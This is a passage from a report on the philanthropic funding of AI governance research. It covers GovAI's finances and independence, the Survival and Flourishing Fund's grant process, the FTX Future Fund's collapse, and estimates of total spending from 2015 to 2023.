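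GovAI said it left Oxford in 2021 because DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior role and the university would not let him hold both positions. The centre's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his appointment there. GovAI added that it had already considered setting up a nonprofit because the overhead would be much lower and it could expand its activities. Most of its members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. GovAI did not list the freeze among its reasons for leaving.

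The job offer explains the timing, but the hiring freeze probably made leaving more attractive. In its review of 2021, GovAI listed greater flexibility in hiring and fundraising among the most significant results of the move. Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group, became acting director. Dafoe stayed on as president, an advisory role, while working at DeepMind.

GovAI had left Oxford but was not yet a legal entity, so it needed a fiscal sponsor to hold its money. The Centre for Effective Altruism, whose legal entity was later renamed Effective Ventures, took on this role. Garfinkel ran GovAI day to day, but the sponsor's trustees had final authority over it. GovAI's advisory board could only make recommendations, although GovAI promised to follow them.

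According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the separation from Effective Ventures was complete by the end of 2024. GovAI now consists of an American charity and a British nonprofit company it controls. The advisory board became a board of directors with legal responsibility for the organisation. Dafoe and Ajeya Cotra left the board at that point. Cotra, an employee of Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder, had been one of its five advisers for about three years.

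### Other donors and Open Philanthropy's share

GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021. If that figure includes the December grant, Open Philanthropy supplied two-thirds of it. The other donors included the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the Long-Term Future Fund and a donor who gave through Effective Giving. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a regranting programme.

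EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* reports that by July 2022 GovAI had received over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded another $116,000 in 2023 (Longterm Wiki, *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*) and $756,000 in 2025 (Longterm Wiki, *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*). Of the 2025 award, $696,000 was a matching pledge that depended on GovAI raising money from others. If GovAI claimed it all, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has given about $1.5 million, less than a tenth of Open Philanthropy's known total.

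The centre has attracted other supporters since it left Oxford. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) names the Waking Up Foundation and the Fickel Family Foundation as large donors, and mentions more than $100,000 in small donations. The investor Frank Batten IV, several anonymous donors and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, gave in 2024. GovAI does not publish the size of these gifts.

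GovAI's spending can be used to estimate how much it depends on Open Philanthropy. GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023 and $6.07 million in 2024. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives $11.9 million for 2025, for a three-year total of about $21.9 million. Open Philanthropy's awards from May 2023 to June 2025 come to $12.7 million, or 58 percent of that total. If half of the December 2021 grant paid for work in 2023, the share rises to 64 percent.

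The May 2025 award would raise the share further, while any money GovAI had not spent by the end of 2025 would lower it. Open Philanthropy probably paid for between half and three-quarters of GovAI's work in those years. This estimate fits GovAI's statement, from before the 2024 separation, that most of its funding had come from Open Philanthropy.

GovAI's leaders have said for years that they want to depend less on a few donors. They expected to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024, and a year later they expected to do so in 2025. The report for 2025 names many new staff but no fundraiser. Finding other money has become harder as the organisation has grown. If Open Philanthropy covered 60 percent of the 2025 budget, it would contribute about $7 million, more than nine times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered that year.

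In early 2025 three of GovAI's five directors also held posts at other organisations that Open Philanthropy funded: Tasha McCauley at RAND, Helen Toner at CSET, and Toby Ord at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. If Open Philanthropy lost interest in AI governance, GovAI would lose most of its income, and those organisations would lose funding too. This does not mean that Open Philanthropy controlled the directors' decisions.

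### Ties to AI companies

GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* policy, which predates the 2024 separation, states that the centre "does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations". It also rules out any gift that the centre believes might compromise its independence or accuracy. The ban on company money covers AI companies, but the word "currently" leaves room to change it. In 2022, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called for a permanent ban, arguing that researchers who hope for a company's money later may already avoid offending it.

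The ban also applies only to companies, so it does not exclude people who became rich from AI shares or foundations that hold such shares. Outsiders also cannot always check where a gift came from. The 2021 review originally named a donor that had asked to remain anonymous. When a reader asked about it, GovAI removed the name and said only that the donor was a nonprofit with funding from outside the AI industry.

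Dafoe's job at DeepMind was a more direct conflict of interest, because GovAI studies how governments might regulate AI companies. Readers on the forum asked how GovAI could do this impartially while a DeepMind employee helped lead it. GovAI replied that most of its policy work had been cautious, and that in this work it had rarely judged whether there should be more or less regulation. It added that people would withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict, for example if GovAI ranked companies by how responsible they were.

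Withdrawing from a decision works well for a ranking, which is a separate piece of work, but less well for the choice of research topics, which a leader can influence over several years without making any decision that looks like a conflict. Dafoe's departure from the board ended this particular problem.

GovAI still works closely with companies. Its researchers comment on AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out the risks the developers consider unacceptable and how they will avoid them. This advice may make the frameworks better, and the researchers learn things from the companies that are not in published documents. The work also gives the researchers a reason to stay on good terms with companies they may need to criticise. Staff also move between GovAI and the industry. GovAI's head of partnerships and its research manager both left for Anthropic during 2023 and early 2024.

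### Staff and fellowships

GovAI had about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024 and twice as many by the end of 2025. These figures include Research Scholars, who spend a year at the centre and often work on loan to a government department or the OECD. During 2025, GovAI had 15 scholars, and its permanent research team grew from 11 to 17.

The largest training programme is the Seasonal Fellowship. Fellows spend three months on a research project with a supervisor, attend seminars and meet people who work in the field. The first cohort had four people, and by 2022 GovAI was taking 12 a year. The programme then grew quickly, but the number of applicants grew much faster.

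| Year | Fellows | Applicants | Fellows per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 24 | 670 | 36 |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 | 3.7 |
| 2025 | 81 | 18,000 | 4.5 |

The director's letter in the 2025 report gives 74 fellows for that year, but 81 is more likely to be the full count because it matches the growth rates elsewhere in the report. GovAI expected to host about 100 fellows in 2026.

About 60 percent of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. The others are mostly in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including technical AI safety. Fellows have gone to the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and the US Department of Commerce. Others have joined think tanks such as RAND and the AI Now Institute, or companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

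Lennart Heim's career shows what the programme can do at its best. He arrived as a winter fellow with limited experience, became a Research Scholar and then joined the staff. Within about two years he was a leading expert on governing AI by controlling computing hardware. In 2024 he left to lead a team at RAND.

Former fellows who responded to a 2024 survey estimated, on average, that the fellowship had advanced their careers by a year and would increase their future impact by half. These are guesses by people who chose to respond, most of whom had good reason to feel grateful. They can't know what they would have done if GovAI had turned them down, and people chosen from hundreds of applicants may well have found jobs in the field anyway.

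GovAI could test this by following the applicants it only just rejected. Suppose 60 percent of a cohort of 81 fellows, or about 49 people, were working in AI governance a year later. If 40 percent of the rejected applicants were too, the fellowship would have added about 16 people to the field. If only 10 percent were, it would have added about 40. With 18,000 applicants, GovAI should easily find enough people for a comparison. It has built a database of its former fellows' careers but has not published such a study.

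GovAI also runs a part-time online course on AI policy, which sixteen people completed in 2025. The course disrupts participants' existing jobs much less than spending three months in London would.

### Research and its influence

GovAI's staff and affiliates wrote or contributed to more than 60 papers, articles and other outputs between January 2023 and March 2024. One of the best known is *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper on the most capable general-purpose AI models. It argues that these models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once people are using a model, and it is hard to stop those abilities from spreading. The paper proposes safety standards and considers ways to enforce them, including licences for developers.

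Witnesses cited the paper in testimony to both houses of Congress. Although GovAI refused company money, the paper's 24 authors included Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Their involvement matters because some critics argue that licensing would favour the largest developers. But people who build the models know things about them that outside researchers do not, and the paper also discusses the drawbacks of regulation.

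Another 2023 project asked experts from companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible safety practices for AI developers. The experts agreed on many of the practices more than the researchers had expected. GovAI shared the results with policymakers in Britain and the EU, who could use them to answer companies that called a particular practice unreasonable.

Some of the later work quantifies the risks. In a 2025 report, Luca Righetti estimated how AI might change the danger of a biological attack by one person acting alone. He assumed that AI would enable an extra 10 percent of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year.

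Dividing 12,000 by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on the size of a very rare event. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave similar median estimates but were very uncertain. The report is useful mainly because it shows the assumptions, so someone who thinks an epidemic would kill far fewer people can change that number and recalculate.

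GovAI has also moved into economics. Its researchers worked on a randomised trial in which AI tools raised productivity by 34 to 140 percent on most of the legal tasks tested. Another study found that a large data centre would cost about the same in the United States as in the United Arab Emirates, which suggests that American companies are building in the Emirates for reasons other than cost.

Citations and briefings are weak evidence that research changed a policy. GovAI's clearest route to influence has been through people with official roles. Markus Anderljung, who directed its policy and research work, helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a vice-chair. The code explains how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Others helped write the International AI Safety Report or worked inside the British government. They could affect the text of a policy,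 although they shared that work with many other people.

### What independence gained and cost

The biggest gain from independence was probably in hiring. FHI could barely recruit after 2020, whereas GovAI doubled its staff in two years. GovAI was also free to open a programme in Washington in October 2025 and to move its British office from Oxford to London, closer to officials and a larger pool of recruits. Its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* emphasises work with both major American parties.

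An independent organisation can also set salaries without following a university's pay scale. GovAI does not publish its pay, but staff costs were about 60 percent of its spending in both 2024 and 2025. If each fellow counts as a quarter of a year's work, these costs averaged roughly $107,000 per person in 2024 and $129,000 in 2025. The averages include taxes and visa costs and cover both junior fellows and senior managers, so they do not show how much more any researcher earned than at Oxford.

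GovAI's accounts do not clearly show the lower overhead it had hoped for. In 2023 it spent $1.1 million, or 28 percent of its budget, on what it called overheads. That figure may include items a university would charge separately, so it is not directly comparable with Oxford's rate. Leaving its fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, then created more administrative work. GovAI more than doubled its operations team in 2024 to take over tasks the sponsor had handled, and it later hired an office manager and a lawyer. Spending on facilities and equipment, mainly rent, rose from about $600,000 in 2024 to about $2.4 million in 2025, though part of that was the one-off cost of fitting out the London office.

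GovAI also cannot award degrees. A three-month fellowship can help someone get a policy job, but an aspiring professor usually needs a doctorate, which Open Philanthropy now pays Oxford to offer. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) records a grant of £4,251,555 over four years for a programme in technical AI governance, including money for postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics. New doctoral students have since joined the initiative.

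A university's name can also reassure officials who have never heard of a research group, and the university can keep the group going between grants. However, Oxford would not have been a secure host for GovAI, because it closed FHI in April 2024. By then GovAI's staff worked for a separate organisation, so the closure did not end their contracts.

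## Cryptocurrency fortunes and regranting funds, 2019 to 2023

GovAI and others wanted to depend less on Open Philanthropy, and between 2019 and 2023 several newer funds seemed to offer an alternative. Jaan Tallinn gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where changing panels of advisers recommend grants. The Long-Term Future Fund pooled money from many donors and made small grants, often to individuals. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised far larger sums through the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed within nine months.

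Much of the new money came from cryptocurrency. Bankman-Fried had made his fortune in it, Tallinn had invested heavily in it after Skype, and Vitalik Buterin's 2021 cryptocurrency gift had made the Future of Life Institute (FLI) rich. These donors' wealth therefore tended to rise and fall together.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with about $2 million that Tallinn had given to BERI, the charity that later helped GovAI host visiting researchers. The fund, which describes itself as a "virtual fund", collects applications and organises their evaluation, and donors then choose which grants to pay for. According to its published list, it recommended about $76 million in grants in its first five years, for biosecurity, technical AI research and other causes as well as governance.

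| Year | Recommended grants |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.8 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.2 million |
| 2023 | $31.2 million |

The last figure probably understates Tallinn's giving. Lightspeed Grants, which had a similar pool of applicants and the same largest donor, ran alongside SFF's second round of 2023.

SFF chooses grants through the S-process, short for "simulation process". Tallinn picks a panel of recommenders, partly at random. They declare their conflicts of interest, read the applications and enter three judgments about each applicant: how much good the first dollar would do, how much money the applicant could use before another dollar would do no good, and how quickly the value of each extra dollar falls between those two points. Software then simulates the spending by going through the recommenders in turn, each time giving $1,000 to the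 applicant that recommender thinks would use it best, given what the applicant has already received from the others.

The recommenders study the result, discuss their most important disagreements and revise their numbers. Donors enter similar judgments about the recommenders, and these judgments determine how much money each recommender directs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) says that donors could adjust the final amounts in that round and may always make grants the process did not endorse.

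An invented example shows how this differs from a vote. A donor has $600,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally. Three groups have applied, and the table gives the value each recommender places on a group's first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Law centre | 10, 9, 8 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Think tank | 6, 4, 2 | 6, 4, 2 |
| Fellowship | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 5 |

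To keep the example short, each turn is worth $100,000 instead of $1,000. Ana gives all three of her turns to the law centre because she values its third $100,000 at 8 and the think tank's first at 6. Ben gives two turns to the fellowship and his third to the think tank, because he values a third $100,000 for the fellowship at 5 and the think tank's first at 6. The law centre ends with $300,000, the fellowship with $200,000 and the think tank with $100,000.

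If the software averaged the two sets of values and funded the six uses with the highest averages, the think tank, which both recommenders quite like, would get $200,000 instead of $100,000. The fellowship, which only Ben likes, would get $100,000 instead of $200,000. If the donor instead trusted Ana more and let her direct $400,000, all of it would go to the law centre, because she values its fourth $100,000 at 7. Ben would spend his two turns on the fellowship, and the think tank would get nothing.

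SFF intends this result because it wants to support projects that excite at least one recommender. This is close to the hits-based giving that Karnofsky had argued for. The drawback is that a recommender who thinks a project is harmful cannot vote it down. In the example, Ana can give the fellowship a zero, but she can stop the grant only by changing Ben's mind or the donor's. This matters more in governance than in most research, because a policy campaign can do damage if it succeeds.

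The process also favors applicants who ask for a lot. By default, the value assigned to each additional dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the amount the recommender believes the group can use. If a recommender rates a group's first dollar at 10 and believes it can use $200,000, the value falls to 5 at $100,000. If the group persuades the recommender that it could use $1 million, the value at $100,000 is still 9, which places the group ahead of many more rivals for the next dollar. Recommenders can correct for this, but they did so only partly.

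Outsiders can see the grant amounts more easily than the reasons for them. Only three of the six people who served as recommenders in the first half of 2023 agreed to have their names published.

### SFF's governance grants

About a tenth of SFF's recommendations from 2019 to 2023 went to the groups below, all of which work largely on governance or policy.

| Recipient | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
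| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, London (also listed as Alpenglow) | 2021–2023 | $3,635,000 |
| GovAI | 2021–2023 | $1,181,000 |
| The Future Society | 2020–2023 | $657,000 |
| BERI's work with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | 2023 | $522,000 |
| Legal Priorities Project | 2021–2023 | $483,000 |
| Rethink Priorities, AI governance team | 2023 | $402,000 |
| CSIS, AI governance project | 2023 | $291,000 |
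| Oxford China Policy Lab | 2022–2023 | $263,000 |
| **Total** | | **$7,434,000** |

The true figure for AI governance could be lower, because the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which received almost half the total, also advises the British government on biological risks. It could also be higher, since the table leaves out groups with a broader interest in future generations or international institutions.

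SFF can make a quick "speculation grant" before a round is finished, and the applicant keeps the full amount even if the panel eventually recommends less. GovAI had a speculation grant of $315,000 in early 2023 and a recommendation of $116,000, so it was due $315,000, although the main list shows only the smaller number. Including awards for 2025, SFF's support for GovAI comes to about $1.9 million, more than the total of $1.5 million in secondary databases.

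The S-process can serve many donors at once, but few joined. Jed McCaleb, who co-founded the cryptocurrency company Ripple, gave about $1 million in 2020 and 2021. FLI joined as a donor in 2023 and funded nearly all of that autumn's recommended grants to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, The Future Society and the Oxford China Policy Lab. Some of Buterin's cryptocurrency probably reached governance researchers this way. More than 90 percent of the five-year total came from Tallinn.

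The pool of recipients was also narrow. In the second half of 2021, most of the $9.6 million went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism. The recommenders had trouble finding enough good uses for the money, and any one of them would have returned a substantial part of it if allocating the full sum alone.

SFF has since grown. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a breakdown posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts that year's total at $34.33 million, of which about $29 million was for AI. The main round of 2026 should distribute $63.64 million, more than twice the top of SFF's own estimate. Dustin Moskovitz, an important new SFF donor whose fortune already supported Open Philanthropy, is helping to pay for most of those grants.

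### Small grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

SFF mostly supports organisations. Individuals who wanted funding to spend a few months learning the subject could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, part of Effective Altruism Funds, which has made grants since 2017. A small committee picks the recipients. The fund's median grant for AI safety, broadly defined, has been about $25,000, compared with about $257,000 at Open Philanthropy.

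Three governance grants from April 2019 are typical in size. Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER, received $40,000 to develop role-playing exercises in which participants act as governments and AI companies. Tegan McCaslin received $30,000 for independent research on AI forecasting and strategy, and Alex Lintz received $17,900 for a two-day workshop for Europeans considering careers in AI governance. A foundation that needs months to investigate a grant would not have been an obvious source of funding for any of them.

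Avin's exercise, later named Intelligence Rising, shows how a small grant can lead to larger ones, though grants that led nowhere are much harder to trace. SFF recommended $49,256 in 2024 and $523,000 in 2026 for Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs the exercise. The first $40,000 may have mattered a great deal, but Avin already had a post at Cambridge and might have found the money elsewhere.

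The Long-Term Future Fund accepts donations from anyone. In 2022, about half of its money came from direct donations and another 40 percent came from Open Philanthropy. SFF recommended $2.8 million for the fund between 2021 and 2023. A researcher with a grant from the fund might therefore appear to have a new backer while still depending largely on Moskovitz and Tallinn. Totals for the field can also count the same dollar twice, once when SFF gives it to the fund and again when the fund gives it to a researcher.

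### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened to applicants on 28 February 2022. Its head, Nick Beckstead, had helped decide Open Philanthropy's contribution to FLI's 2015 grant competition. At launch, the fund said it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle spend up to $1 billion. By comparison, SFF's recommendations for all of 2022 totaled $18.2 million.

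The FTX Future Fund's staff wanted to test ways of giving money away quickly. They gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to spend on projects of their choice. According to *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, the fund looked for people with good ideas that its staff would probably miss, and preferred those without easy access to money. The staff checked each proposal for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours.

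A fast grant decision could determine what someone did next. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student with an offer from a law firm. The Future Fund approved a grant within 24 hours, and Leach went into biosecurity policy.

FTX Future Fund (2022) reported the results to mid-June. It had approved 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

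| Method | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million |
| Open call, with over 1,700 applicants | 69 | $26 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million |

The staff thus chose the recipients of more than half the money. Regranting was also concentrated. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, and 11 awards of $500,000 or more accounted for about three-quarters of the $31 million.

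The FTX Future Fund judged its regranting programme a success because it found projects the staff would not otherwise have heard of. The fund also estimated that it would have been happy to make about 80 percent of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. So the programme mainly helped the staff find projects, and the regrantors' independent judgment affected perhaps $6 million in grants. The staff were assessing their own programme after a few months. The fund also paid regrantors partly by the volume of their grants, which gave them a reason to spend.

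The open call disappointed the staff, who had hoped that technology founders from outside the movement would propose new projects. Despite the new donor and the fast application form, most of the promising applications came from effective altruists or people already working in the field.

### What FTX promised and what it paid

By June, 76 of the approved grants were for AI, worth $20 million or 15 percent of the money. By August the AI total was probably about $32 million. Most of the grants described in detail were for technical research and training, such as $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. The clearest governance grant was $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists for two people to work on skilled immigration and AI policy for three years. Six grants worth $2 million concerned relations between great powers and may have included some AI policy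 work.

The Future Fund approved these sums but never published a matching account of what it had paid. Unlike the billion dollars mentioned at the launch, approved grants were promised to particular recipients, but they could still be unpaid when the money ran out. About $1 million in commitments to AI governance is easy to identify, but the amount that recipients received is unknown.

In early November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In their letter, they wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of using billions of dollars of customers' deposits to cover losses at his trading firm.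 He denied it, but a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

Recipients that had already been paid also risked having to return the money. American bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company try to recover gifts the company made while insolvent in the two years before it filed. A charity's good faith is not enough to protect it, because it gave the company nothing of equal value in return. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within the two years. The federation could have lost two-thirds of its grant if it had agreed to yearly instalments, or faced a demand for the full $1 million after hiring its staff if it had taken everything at once.

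Some university researchers never received the money FTX had promised them, while others tried to return their grants before a court could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). The largest known repayment among effective altruist charities came from Effective Ventures, then GovAI's fiscal sponsor. Its British and American charities agreed in late 2023 to pay the bankrupt company about $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The two charities housed many projects, and the settlement does not show how much of the money, if any, had been for AI governance.

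### How other funders responded

Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants. In November 2022 Karnofsky announced a pause on most of its new commitments to longtermist work. Open Philanthropy lifted the pause in January 2023 but held new grants to a higher standard than before.

A funder trying to do the most good with a limited sum should raise its bar when other funding disappears. Suppose two funders have $100 million each and together can pay for the best 200 projects, at $1 million apiece. If one funder disappears, the other can pay for only the best 100. It should now reject the rest, including some it would have funded a month earlier. An applicant whose work had not changed could therefore fail in 2023 after succeeding in 2022.

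Governance groups that Open Philanthropy had strong reason to fund did well despite this. In 2023 Open Philanthropy increased its support for RAND and GovAI. Tallinn also gave more, and SFF's recommendations rose by about 70 percent from 2022 to 2023. New groups and individuals probably suffered most, because they had no long relationship with either donor.

### Fortunes in one volatile asset

The FTX collapse involved fraud, and the money Bankman-Fried gave away turned out to belong largely to other people. It also involved a risk that honest donors face, which is that a fall in the price of one asset can leave them unable to give what they promised.

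A donor who owns $100 million of a cryptocurrency might promise an institute $10 million a year for five years. If the price then drops by 80 percent before the first payment, the remaining $20 million covers only two years. If the donor sells half the coins on the day of the promise, they can set aside the full $50 million, and the crash affects only the other half. But they also give up any later gains on the coins they sold, which donors who became rich by refusing to sell may find hard to accept.

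Tallinn made a more cautious pledge, tied to the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. For each year from 2020 to 2024, he promised to give at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price for one unit of ether. The lowest price was about $880 in 2022, which made the minimum $17.6 million, and about $1,190 in 2023, which raised it to $23.8 million. Recipients could not know the amount in advance, but a crash in ether's price would also reduce what Tallinn had to give.

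Adding cryptocurrency donors spread the field's risk less than one might expect from their number. In 2022, ether lost about two-thirds of its value, and shares in Meta (formerly Facebook), the source of much of Moskovitz's wealth, fell by 64 percent. A research group with grants from Open Philanthropy, SFF and FTX would have had three funders that all lost wealth in the same year.

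## How much was spent from 2015 to 2023, and how to estimate it

Private donors concerned with catastrophic risk or national security spent roughly $150 million on AI governance work between 2015 and 2023. Adding the main grants for AI ethics and the public interest brings the total to about $190 million. Both figures are estimates, and the first could be anywhere from $120 million to $190 million, depending only on what the grants are assumed to have paid for.

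No official total exists. American foundations' tax returns list grants by recipient, not by field. Open Philanthropy has a public grants database, but its categories do not match the field of AI governance research. Open Philanthropy files its largest award to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) under "Global Catastrophic Risks" and other FHI grants under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Adding up only the grants labelled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" would miss these FHI grants and include a great deal of technical research.

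### What to count

The estimate covers private money for governance research, for training researchers and for communicating the research to officials. It excludes government grants, AI companies' spending on their own staff, and technical safety research. Open Philanthropy's figures do not separate research from advice, which prevents a cleaner count of research alone.

The narrow series covers Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Long-Term Future Fund, the FTX Future Fund, the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition and the donors behind the Horizon fellowship. The wide series adds four sources:

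- the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund
- the Leverhulme Trust's centre at Cambridge
- the Nuffield Foundation's money for the Ada Lovelace Institute
- the MacArthur and Ford foundations' grants to AI Now and Data & Society

Hewlett's Cyber Initiative is in neither series, because very little of it was for AI at first.

Even the size of a single grant can be uncertain. Open Philanthropy lists its 2020 grant to 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, at $3,457,284. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2020)* lists $2,893,125, perhaps because the larger figure includes a later increase or money from a second payer. Longterm Wiki's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems* records three changes to that contract's amount between October 2020 and May 2021. These discrepancies hardly affect a field-wide total. The two figures for 80,000 Hours differ by $564,159, but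 at most 35 percent of that grant supported AI governance, so the choice changes the total by less than $200,000.

The share of each grant that supported governance matters much more.

### Open Philanthropy's 37 grants

The list of 37 grants that Open Philanthropy made from 2015 to 2020 groups them into three bands, based on rough guesses at the share that supported AI governance. The list does not give amounts, so calculating a total requires matching each entry to an award.

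The calculation below uses exact amounts for 25 of the 37 grants, though two of these, to Oxford in 2020, are only probable matches. Nine other grants count as $273,000 each, the average of the known awards in the top band excluding the one to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Three general support grants to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) count as $145,000 each, the average of the five it received between 2016 and 2020. These estimates have little effect on the middle total, which would rise by about $5.5 million if each of the nine grants were worth $1 million.

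The low total uses the bottom of each band (90, 35 and 0 percent), the high total uses the top (100, 90 and 35 percent), and the middle total uses the midpoints.

| Share for AI governance | Grants | Awards | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 percent | 22 | $60.7 million | $54.7 million | $57.7 million | $60.7 million |
| 35 to 90 percent | 4 | $30.8 million | $10.8 million | $19.3 million | $27.7 million |
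| Below 35 percent | 11 | $27.2 million | $0 | $4.8 million | $9.5 million |
| **Total** | **37** | **$118.7 million** | **$65.4 million** | **$81.7 million** | **$98.0 million** |

Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

CSET's first award, of $55 million, and the 2017 grant to OpenAI, of $30 million, make up 87 percent of the middle estimate of the total. The other 35 grants come to between $5.4 million and $16 million, with a middle estimate of $10.7 million, so a typical AI governance grant from Open Philanthropy in those years was small.

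The CSET grant adds a lot to the total but little uncertainty, because the share counted ranges only from 90 to 100 percent. The OpenAI grant is in the widest band, so it contributes between $10.5 million and $27 million. That $16.5 million difference is about half the gap between the low and high totals. If the 37 grants were of similar size, guesses that were too high for some would tend to cancel guesses that were too low for others, but no other single grant is likely to have an error large enough to cancel a large one on the $30 million OpenAI grant.

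Whether the OpenAI grant belongs in the count is also debatable, because OpenAI was mainly a technical laboratory. Campos and Schiff report that defenders of the grant argued it might have given Open Philanthropy more influence over OpenAI's approach and led OpenAI to pay more attention to safety. Influence over a company fits Open Philanthropy's definition of governance, which includes practice as well as research. A definition limited to research would exclude most of the $30 million. Leaving out the whole grant reduces the middle total to $63 million.

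The lowest band has a similar but smaller problem. Almost all its money went to FHI and related posts at Oxford ($16.8 million) and to 80,000 Hours ($8.8 million). The 80,000 Hours total includes $510,000 that Open Philanthropy gave in 2018 as general support for free careers advice. Some readers of that advice went into AI policy, but nobody can say what fraction of the website's budget to attribute to them.

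### From awards to yearly spending

These totals are the amounts Open Philanthropy awarded. Recipients spend the money later, often over several years. Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series* records a $400,000 grant over two years from 2018. Dividing it evenly gives an estimate of $200,000 spent in each of 2018 and 2019.

Many awards have no clear term, so the estimate assigns them one based on size. It counts an award under $1 million, such as the $496,540 that Open Philanthropy recommended in June 2020 for more Wilson Center seminars, entirely in the year it was made. It spreads awards of $1 million to $10 million over two years and larger ones over three. If a multi-year award was made in the second half of a year, the estimate starts counting it the following January.

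Spreading grants over the years they cover greatly changes the trend. CSET had five years to spend its $55 million from Open Philanthropy, so about $11 million belongs in each year. Counting by award date puts all $55 million in 2019, and funding in Open Philanthropy's top band then appears to collapse to about $3 million in 2020.

Spreading awards evenly over their terms can also give misleading annual figures, as it does for CSET. Its August 2021 award of $38.9 million was for three years, or $13 million a year, and its first award still had two years to run. Adding the annual amounts would give CSET $24 million for 2022, before counting a separate $8 million award from January 2021. But The Hoya reported in 2021 that the centre could fund itself through 2025. The estimate therefore gives CSET $11 million in each of its first two years and divides the other $79.9 million evenly over the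 next five, at about $16 million a year. This moves about $19 million of spending to after 2023.

Another adjustment avoids counting the same money twice. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of the roughly $7 million that FLI awarded in its 2015 competition, so the estimate includes only the awards to researchers. Similarly, it includes what the Long-Term Future Fund paid out but not what Open Philanthropy and SFF paid in. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. This was technical research, but a wider count that combined public and philanthropic money could easily include that $5 million twice.

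British grants also need converting into dollars. Open Philanthropy reports two grants to FHI's scholars programme worth £1,298,023, or $1,586,224 at the time, about $1.22 to the pound. The Leverhulme Trust's £10 million was worth about $15 million when the trust announced it in 2015, but $12.2 million at the later rate of $1.22. Since Cambridge was to spend the money over ten years, the 2015 rate would overstate its value in dollars. The estimate uses $1.30 to the pound for British grants that lack a conversion of their own, and does not adjust for inflation.

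### Extending the count to 2023

Open Philanthropy did not publish what share of each later grant went to governance, so the estimate sorts its grants from 2021 onward into the same three bands. Grants plainly meant for governance go in the top band, grants to Horizon and the forecasting project AI Impacts go in the middle band, and grants to FHI and 80,000 Hours stay in the lowest.

In 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded at least $26.8 million for work that was wholly or largely on governance, not counting Horizon. Half of this was a $13.3 million grant to MIT for research on trends in AI and their effects. The Washington think tank CNAS received $4.8 million, and Rethink Priorities, a research group, received $2.7 million. In 2023 the largest awards were $16 million to RAND and $6.9 million to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Epoch's work is not all about policy, but Open Philanthropy had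 put an earlier MIT grant for similar research in the top band. Open Philanthropy also gave AI Impacts $620,000 that year.

The inputs vary in quality:

| Input | What is measured | What is guessed |
|---|---|---|
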